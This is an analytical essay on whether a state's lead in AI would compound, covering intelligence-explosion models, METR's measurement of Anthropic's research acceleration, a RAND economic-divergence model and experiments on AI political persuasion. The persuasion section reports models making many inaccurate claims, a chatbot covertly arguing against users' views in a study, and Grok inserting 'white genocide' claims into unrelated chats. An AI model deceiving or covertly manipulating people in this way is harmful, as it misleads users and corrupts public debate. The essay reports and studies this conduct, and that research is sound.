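The leader would depend least on public research during a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and so become better at improving it, without needing more chips. In Daniel Eth and Davidson's 2025 model, the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a given stock of chips can do.

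Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes more effort than the last. But once AI does the research, each doubling also doubles the rate at which effort accumulates. Combining the two, the time needed for each doubling is the time needed for the previous one multiplied by

2^(1/r − 1)

The loop speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The table shows how much this matters if the first doubling takes six months.

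| r | Time needed for the fifth doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 months |
| 1 | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 2.4 months |
| 2 | 1.5 months |

A fixed delay leaves a rival further behind in efficiency as the loop speeds up. With r at 1.5, a rival six months behind on the same path starts with half the leader's efficiency and has only a tenth of it 18 months later. Davidson makes the same head-start argument about economies, over a much longer timescale.

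Scarce computing power could stop the loop. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only 46 per cent. In the Eth–Davidson loop, this raises the value of r needed for an explosion from 1 to about 1.8. Better software might let researchers run each test on fewer chips, which would lower the threshold again. Eth and Davidson thought the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns, but this remains a judgement because nobody has observed r in a laboratory where AI does all the research.

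The need for chips also limits how much rivals gain from a leak. A rival that stole all the leader's ideas would still have to run its systems and test its own improvements on the chips it owns.

### How fast the leaders are moving now

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure a leading developer's speed. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI.

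METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate, from an index that combines many tests, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

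When research runs at 1.9 times the old rate, a nine-month copying delay equals about 17 months of progress at the old rate. This lengthens the lead, but to much less than the 7.5 years in the worked example.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises METR's finding that no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration had yet appeared, but notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

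Doubling the pace of progress may have required a much larger boost to research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. More capable models come from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms in turn depend on both research labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

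Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks this could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. By the same arithmetic, though, AI that makes researchers ten times as productive makes models improve only twice as fast. A rival with equally productive AI might speed up its copying by more than that, because it could skip most of the leader's failed experiments.

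Other explanations attribute less of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy them more chips for experiments, and that counting those chips brings AI's share below half. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, for the same reason. The rate of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and for Anthropic's in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lends this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, though it was published in April and predates much of the data that METR used.

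If nostalgebraist is right, METR's headline finding is partly evidence of leakage, because a method that sped up one company reached another about a year later, and the second company then caught up. METR's comparison is compatible with this, since the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when the data include models from all developers.

A second set of data comes from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

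This striking number comes from a narrow test, which used text from OpenAI's own code and included only a few models from after the break, out of 13 in total. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss doesn't account for the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write software. Broader indexes of capability don't show the same break. METR researchers have suggested that the discrepancy might arise because models differ in how well they use longer answers, but this is a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed note, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

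The rapid progress may also have been OpenAI catching up. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. Such a burst would not continue, and a rival that had not fallen behind on pretraining would have nothing to copy. Cotra and colleagues' analysis cannot rule this out, because a few months of rapid progress look the same whether a company is catching up with its own backlog or entering an explosion.

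The third piece of evidence is about one part of research, choosing good experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them. A model's score on each problem was how much computing power it needed to match the best human expert who had tried that problem. There were 24 experts in all, with at least two per problem.

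Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best expert, an advantage of 2.3 times, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The comparison covered only eight problems, so the uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Since December 2025 the best models' advantage has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has not sped up in the same way and still takes more than 14 months to double. Needing less computing power to reach a given result helps a leader that is short of chips, but it is weaker evidence that the leader will find things its rivals cannot.

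*TasteVal* also gives the researcher a problem, whereas choosing one is a large part of good research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing that skill by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher. If models are still poor at choosing directions, people will go on doing it, and a lead could leak when they change employers.

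### What already leaks

Chinese developers trail the American leaders but are competitive with some American companies. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* combines tests in fields such as finance and software into an index. On 6 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the index with 68.9 per cent. The highest-placed Chinese model, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, scored 55.2 per cent, just below Meta's best model and slightly above Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company.

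Converting the 14-point gap into a lag in months would require the date on which an American model first scored 55.2 on the same tests, but the tests change as models improve. Public scores also leave out the models that companies keep for their own use. Mowshowitz notes that including Anthropic's internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, so the leader may be further ahead than its public scores show.

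The lag for single techniques is easier to date. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which works in a similar way, in January 2025. That four-month lag is much shorter than the nine months in the worked example, but it may be an unusually easy case, since OpenAI had in effect shown which approach worked. Nostalgebraist's comparison implies a delay of about a year between two San Francisco companies, even though staff move between them. Similar techniques can therefore spread at very different speeds, which an average lag would conceal.

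AI affects these channels differently. Training a model on a rival's outputs requires only access to the rival's product, and automation makes it faster. Hiring away a researcher takes as long as before, and the new employee may know less if AI systems made the important discoveries. Developers can choose what to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their pretraining losses, but Anthropic told METR that its redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other developers, so it evidently believes its rivals could use what it knows.

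Theft is the hardest channel to measure. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at leading AI companies think the Chinese state has probably penetrated those companies already. This is second-hand, and the experts may have been guessing. If they are right, theft has not been enough to close the gap, perhaps because China has fewer advanced chips with which to use what it steals.

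The wording of a no-attack commitment could affect how quickly a research lead leaks. If the commitment counted espionage and hacking as attacks, the follower would lose one way of catching up, while the leader could continue its research. A follower would therefore have reason to insist that the commitment exclude spying, even though the leader would have reason to include it.

### From discoveries to power

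A discovery gives a state no power until somebody uses it. A new medicine needs trials that last as long as the disease takes to respond, and a new robot needs a factory. Davidson expects the software explosion to end before most of this testing and construction is complete. The rival's AI would then catch up in quality, and the rival might have years to copy the machines that the leader was only beginning to build. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial stages to overlap, so the leader would already own more than half of the world's useful industry by the time the rival had comparable AI.

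A lead in research becomes a lead in industry only as fast as the leader can replace its machines. If the leader replaces a tenth of its machines each year and the rival copies each design after nine months, only about 7.5 per cent of the leader's machines at any time are of a kind the rival cannot yet build. If robots let the leader replace all its machines within a year, the figure is 75 per cent.

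Software is one exception, because a better persuasion system or trading program needs no factory and reaches its users at once. Another is hardware that can have a large effect in small numbers, such as sensors that find a rival's submarines.

The leader would also need help from others. Davidson's example is the chip-machine maker ASML, which keeps important knowledge in its employees' heads and on computers with no internet connection. If the leader offered poor terms, ASML could wait six months and deal with the follower. Kokotajlo replies that the leader could buy the company, recruit its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead, none of which is an attack. Davidson thinks rebuilding ASML's factories through its suppliers would still take many months, which is most of the leader's lead.

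Secrecy also costs a developer revenue. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected to Kokotajlo's original argument on the grounds that a developer that sells nothing falls behind in buying chips. Kokotajlo answered that investors had funded DeepMind through years of losses. But if the economy were doubling every year or two, patient investors would soon be poor compared with those who had backed a company with sales. A government could avoid this problem by taxing the whole economy to fund a secret project. A company could avoid part of it by selling answers while keeping the method on its own computers, as Google does with search, though a rival can train on the answers.

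### A measurement that would settle it

A research lead can be measured by multiplying the leader's speed by the rival's delay. To find the delay, evaluators would give both countries' best internal models the same unpublished tests every few months and record when each side first reached each level. If the leader's speed doubled and the delay stayed at nine months, the lead would double from nine months of ordinary progress to 18. If the delay instead fell to four and a half months, the lead would stay at nine. METR has estimated the speed for one American company. Measuring the delay would require similar access in China, and would have to cover chips and factories as well as test scores.

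Researchers could test the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Davidson sooner, and without any government's permission, by timing engineers on two tasks. Several teams would reproduce the same unfamiliar product, each using AI from a different year. Other teams would use the same AI systems to invent something comparable. If newer AI shortened inventing much more than copying, Kokotajlo would be right that leaks cannot keep up, and a promise that left research unlimited would protect a follower only as long as the leader chose to honor it.

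## Whether a small economic lead widens or closes

A follower that copies the leader's AI can still fall further behind economically, because it also needs businesses that know how to use the AI and enough chips and electricity to run it. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models these factors separately and asks when a lead closes by itself and when it keeps widening. In the widening case, which he calls a decisive economic advantage, no policy open to the follower could restore the balance in time to matter.

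That falls well short of domination. Sytsma writes that the concept is "not a claim about coercive dominance", and he leaves open whether the leader's wealth would bring political or military power, so his model cannot show that growth alone would be decisive.

### Three gaps that feed one another

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them: technology (T, how good each bloc's AI is), deployment (D, how much work AI does in each economy), the hardware that runs AI (H), and income per person (Y). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means parity, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

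In slightly simplified notation, the gaps change each year as follows:

Change in T = s₁ + λ₁T + β × (the smaller of D and H)

Change in D = s₂ + λ₂D + ρT − τ × (D − H, if D is larger than H)

Change in H = s₃ + λ₃H + μY

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| s₁, s₂, s₃ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λ₁ | What the technology gap does by itself: it closes if λ₁ is negative and widens if λ₁ is positive | −0.30 to 0.50 |
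| λ₂ | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How strongly a lead in income adds to the lead in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

With a λ of −0.14, a gap halves in about five years as the follower copies the leader. A positive λ₁ represents an intelligence explosion, because the leader's better AI then helps it extend its technological lead. If investment responds quickly to productivity, the income gap Y equals T + D, or T + H when hardware limits deployment. With slower investment, income takes longer to reflect the other gaps.

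Suppose hardware is plentiful. Developers learn from seeing their AI at work, so wider use improves the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. Even if both gaps would close when left alone, the flywheel outpaces their decay when

βρ > λ₁λ₂

For example, suppose both gaps decay at 0.2 a year. If β and ρ are each 0.1, their product of 0.01 is below 0.04, and the gaps eventually halve about every seven years. If β and ρ are each 0.3, their product of 0.09 is above 0.04, and the gaps eventually double about every seven years. Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling one squares the underlying ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold and then sixteenfold.

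Deployment cannot run ahead of the available chips for long, but a richer leader can buy more of them. It then deploys more AI, learns more and earns more, which pays for further hardware. If investment responds quickly, this reinvestment loop widens the gaps when

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

A shortage of chips can therefore protect the leader's position, because the follower has less income with which to overcome it.

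### Half the simulations end in a hundredfold gap

Most of these quantities are unknown, so Sytsma drew them at random, with every value in a range equally likely. He ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, divided among four lengths of head start and two speeds of investment. He counted an income gap of a hundred to one as extreme. Starting from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades to reach it.

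| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

A longer head start made the extreme outcome more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed, which depended on the feedback.

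The table leaves out the runs that were diverging but had not reached a hundredfold gap by year 20. They made up 16 to 38 per cent of the total, depending on the scenario. Sytsma counts them as decisive economic advantages because their gaps would keep widening. Yet after 20 years the leader was only about 30 per cent richer on average, and a rival with three-quarters of the leader's income could still compete.

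About 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap included an intelligence explosion. Sytsma counts any run with a positive λ₁, however small, as an intelligence explosion, so the explosion may not have been the main cause in every case. Of the 82 runs that reached the gap without one, 80 came from the reinvestment loop and only two from the flywheel alone. About 86 per cent of possible draws with a negative λ₁ meet the flywheel condition, but deployment then outgrows the hardware, and from that point the gap widens only if the leader can keep buying more hardware.

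The extreme runs with an explosion also reached a hundredfold gap faster. Their median was about 10 years, and some took as few as three, according to Sytsma's shorter essay about the study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. Without an explosion, the median was about 14.5 years.

### What a follower can do once the gap is fivefold

Sytsma then reran the extreme cases from the point where the leader's income reached five times the follower's, and let the follower respond. Under denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to the supplies it needs to expand. In the model, this lowers λ₁, weakens learning and reinvestment, and worsens hardware shortages. Under containment, the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries, so the leader gains less from wider use.

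| Follower's response | Extreme outcome averted, with an explosion | Extreme outcome averted, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Where strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in explosion cases and 6.9 years in the others. A case counts as "averted" if the gap was below a hundredfold in year 20, even if the follower had only a sixtieth of the leader's income.

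Denial does a poor job of preventing explosions, partly because Sytsma models it as a small cut. The strong version lowers λ₁ by 0.06, while λ₁ can be as high as 0.5 in these runs. Only about an eighth of the positive range lies below 0.06, so denial can rarely stop the technological lead from reinforcing itself. The size of the cut is illustrative, not an estimate of what real export controls achieve.

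Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the explosion cases, where strong denial averts the extreme outcome about a quarter of the time if the follower acts early, and the success rate falls quickly if the follower waits. It fits the other cases less well, because strong denial works about equally well across the earlier starting points, while moving from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap triples the success rate.

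A follower bound by a no-attack commitment could still try denial, but only if it controlled something the leader needs. So far, denial has come from the country that is ahead, the United States, which has restricted China's access to advanced chips.

### How far the assumptions decide the result

The simulation results depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they cannot be read as odds. A positive λ₁ guarantees divergence in this model whatever the other values are, and five-eighths of the range for λ₁ is positive. More than 60 per cent of the draws were therefore certain to diverge.

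A reader who thinks self-reinforcing technology is more or less likely than that can reweight the results. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ₁, and about 78 per cent of these reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5 per cent of the rest.

| Chance that λ₁ is positive | Share of runs with a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 62.5%, as in Sytsma's draws | 51% |
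| 90% | 70% |

These shares still depend on arbitrary ranges for everything else, but most of the disagreement about the extreme outcome is over whether a lead in AI would be self-reinforcing.

The upper limit for λ₁ matters too, because it determines how fast explosions go. Sytsma takes it from Eth and Davidson's work on software explosions. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. He supposes that automated research would make progress four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards a bloc's technology, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after leaks:

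1.4 × (4 − 1) × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.5

If the leader kept only a tenth of the speed-up, the limit would be about 0.2.

This calculation also treats a steady advantage as if it compounded. A leader whose research runs four times as fast as its rival's adds the same amount to T each year, but in the model λ₁ multiplies T, so the amount added grows with the lead. The two amounts are equal only when T is 1, where the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as its rival's. The difference matters little at the top of the range, because adding 0.5 to T every year would still produce a hundredfold technology gap in about nine years. But adding 0.1 every year would produce only a sevenfold gap after 20 years.

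Many of the leads are also large by the time the head start ends. In an average draw, the head starts in technology and deployment are 0.5 a year each. With fast investment and no feedback, the leader is then 28 per cent richer after three months and more than seven times as rich after 24 months. The three-month runs are therefore the best guide to what happens to a small lead, and between 39 and 46 per cent of them reached a hundredfold gap.

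Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, which removes the bottlenecks that lead Jones and Tonetti to expect slower growth. In an appendix he relaxes this assumption. If A is the amount of AI labour for each unit of human labour, adding 1 per cent to A raises the economy's effective labour by this percentage:

A^ε / (1 + A^ε), where ε = (σ − 1) / σ

Here σ measures how easily AI and human labour replace each other. Sytsma infers that people slow the feedback while AI is scarce and stop mattering once AI does most of the work. Under his formula, this is true only if σ is above 1. With ten units of AI labour for each human one, 1 per cent more AI adds 0.76 per cent to effective labour if σ is 2, but only 0.09 per cent if σ is 0.5. When σ is 0.5, the benefit keeps shrinking as more AI is added. Jones and Tonetti's preferred value for substitution between tasks is below 0.5.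 If people kept even a few essential jobs, the deployment gap could become enormous while adding very little to the income gap.

The model also leaves out every country except the two blocs, which do not trade with each other. A real follower could pool its chips with allies or buy AI from a third country, though it could also lose its partners to the leader. The International Monetary Fund, in *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026), finds that demand for AI is lifting growth in countries that belong to the technology supply chain, so some of the income from the leader's boom goes to others. In the model, catching up does not get easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if it did, the gap would level off at a very large size rather than grow forever.

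### Growth, productivity and AI investment in 2026

The United States has the strongest AI companies, so divergence would presumably show up first in its economy. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second. But single quarters are a poor guide, as growth was only 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026).

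China grew slightly faster even in that strong American quarter. Its output rose by 1.2 per cent from the second quarter to the third, according to official figures reported in 中国网's *前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%* (2026). That is an annual rate of about 4.9 per cent. Third-quarter output was 4.5 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026).

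American productivity also had one good quarter in a more ordinary trend. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reports in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. It was up 2.4 per cent on a year earlier. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, barely above the 2.2 per cent average since 1947.

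AI may account for little of even that. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the recent improvement in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They did most of this work in June, before the strong third quarter. Writing in November in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) thought he saw a small gain from AI but called the signs debatable.

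Investment is the only figure that already looks extraordinary. Furman puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5 per cent of American output, or $840 billion a year. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter, according to the first estimate, reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

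Most of that equipment comes from abroad, so buying it adds little to American output. Furman assumes that imports make up three-quarters of the extra spending and, using the Federal Reserve's economic model, estimates that the build-out has raised output by only about 0.3 per cent. The accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) likewise shows AI investment and AI-related imports roughly cancelling out in third-quarter growth.

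Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment added 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, a much higher figure, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). If his figure includes spending on imported equipment, that would explain much of the difference.

Imported chips still count towards the hardware gap in Sytsma's model, because a data centre can run AI wherever its parts were made. The model uses μ to measure how hardware responds to an income gap. His range for μ corresponds to putting between 0.3 and 10 per cent of output into AI infrastructure each year, so America's 2.5 per cent would be a μ of roughly 0.025. Suppose β is 0.9 and the gaps in technology and hardware both decay at 0.2 a year. The reinvestment loop then widens the lead only if μ is above about 0.036, and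 current spending falls short. If the gaps decay at 0.1 a year, a μ of 0.01 is enough. The comparison is loose, because μ doesn't directly measure how much a country spends, but it suggests that a spending boom of this size could end with the lead either widening or closing, depending on how fast the follower catches up.

It is also unclear whether the reinvestment loop has closed. In the model, the leader buys hardware with income it already has. Carollo and colleagues attribute the American boom to both current and expected demand for AI, so part of the spending anticipates income that has not yet arrived.

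The model gives one bloc the head start in all three areas, but China trails in AI models and may be ahead in putting machines to work. In the first three quarters of 2026, its output of industrial robots rose by 29 per cent on a year earlier and its high-tech manufacturing grew by 14.3 per cent, according to Xinhua. US manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 per cent over the year, according to BLS. Sytsma's essay suggests that China could gain an advantage through deployment and infrastructure without having the best models. However, China's growth does not extend to all investment. 中国网 reports a 7.2 per cent fall in Chinese fixed investment, which includes a collapse in property development.

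### How divergence would first appear

An economy entering the diverging regime would look ordinary at first. Suppose AI has made the leader 5 per cent richer relative to the follower. The table shows how that lead develops if the logarithmic gap grows at 10 or 30 per cent a year.

| Years later | Lead if the gap grows at 10% a year | Lead if the gap grows at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
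| 5 | 8% | 24% |
| 10 | 14% | 2.7-fold |
| 15 | 24% | 81-fold |

In the slower case, the leader would initially grow only about half a percentage point a year faster than the follower. Observers could easily miss that difference in national accounts, because revisions can be larger. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis revised its estimate of American growth in the third quarter of 2026 by 0.9 points within a month. In the faster case, the initial difference is about 1.5 points, which a construction boom could also produce for a year or two.

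Sytsma therefore recommends watching the feedback: how fast businesses deploy AI, how much of the proceeds goes into hardware, and how much developers learn from wider use. If divergence were starting, AI earnings would pay for a growing share of new data centres. Productivity would grow faster at firms that use AI heavily than at similar firms in the follower's economy. The follower would also take longer to match each new American model, unless it was falling behind through hardware alone.

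An advantage that kept increasing would eventually show in the growth figures. A leader that grew two percentage points faster than its rival every year would pull steadily ahead, but in Sytsma's diverging regime the gap in growth rates would itself widen, from two points to three and then five. The end of the data-centre boom would help test whether AI was the cause. Furman's simulation suggests that if construction stopped and AI shares lost their gains, American growth would be about half a point lower the following year. If American growth instead stayed high and moved further above China's each year, AI would be the more likely explanation, because construction could no longer account for it.

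## Whether AI persuasion could change what a state does

A leader in AI could try to change what its rival wants long before its lead showed up in growth figures. It would have to reach people in the rival state, change their minds, and keep them changed until a decision was due, and the new opinion would then have to become policy. It would also have to avoid being exposed in a way that turned the public against it. Researchers have mostly measured how well AI changes minds once a conversation has begun, which is the step AI does best.

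### What one conversation can do

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved participants an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message on the same subject.

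The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The most persuasive set-up moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30 per cent of the model's factual claims in that set-up were inaccurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

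| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| AI models | about 12.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, and the researchers had paid them for about eight hours of preparation. AI's advantage came from writing more, at 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. In a separate trial, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

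In these trials AI was more persuasive than people, but in a contest between states both sides would have AI, and a lead may then give little advantage. From their 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with a hundred times more computing power would make it only about 3 points more persuasive. They also made a small open model as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o by having a second model pick the best of its draft replies, although the second model was built on GPT-4o. A state that is behind could therefore probably build a persuader nearly as good as the leader's. The estimate extrapolates from models of early 2025, so it might not hold for much more capable systems.

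AI shifts support for candidates less than it shifts opinions on policy. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes an experiment in which a chat of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100. That is still a larger shift than campaign video advertisements usually produce. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found, in two surveys of 19,145 people, that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

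### Getting people to have the conversation

A message has to reach people before it can persuade them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, call these steps "receive" and "accept". Most trials ensure that people receive the message by paying them to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, add that such trials leave out whether people regard political outreach by AI as legitimate. The participants also lacked two protections that a rival's public would have: reason to suspect that a hostile government was behind the argument, and replies to it from newspapers and politicians.

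Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used an unmodified version. At the end, some of these other users had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, while the comparison group chatted about autumn.

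The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), with a margin of error that includes zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the campaign shifted opinion by 1 percentage point and the conversation shifted it by 21.

The conditions favoured the covert campaign. The researchers picked an issue on which views are easy to change and paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. When the subject came up too rarely, they added suggested topics and economic news to the chatbot's home page. Even so, four in ten users in the covert group never encountered the subject.

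The tenfold difference between the two results seems to have three causes of similar size:

- **Missed people.** Among users whom the covert argument reached, the estimated effect was 0.068, twice the overall figure.
- **Fading.** The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Among users who had given the chatbot an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimate was 0.14, which is twice as large again. These users were not a random group, so this figure is less secure.
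- **A smaller dose.** That leaves a factor of about two and a half. The covert chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income in a conversation about something else, while the open one spent 212.

A state that wanted a larger effect would have to argue more often or more forcefully, and users would notice. Those in the covert group already rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. The claims were so out of place that they became national news.

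People seldom bring up politics with a chatbot, so it has few chances to persuade them. About 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. This may change. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, though only 1 per cent considered it their most credible source.

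### How long a changed mind lasts

In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. When the 2026 team went back to its participants five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

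Repeating the conversation might sustain the shift in opinion. Suppose each conversation moves opinion by 10 points and 40 per cent of any shift survives a month. With monthly conversations, the shift would eventually level off at about 17 points after each conversation (10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7) and fall to about 7 points before the next. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations add up in this way.

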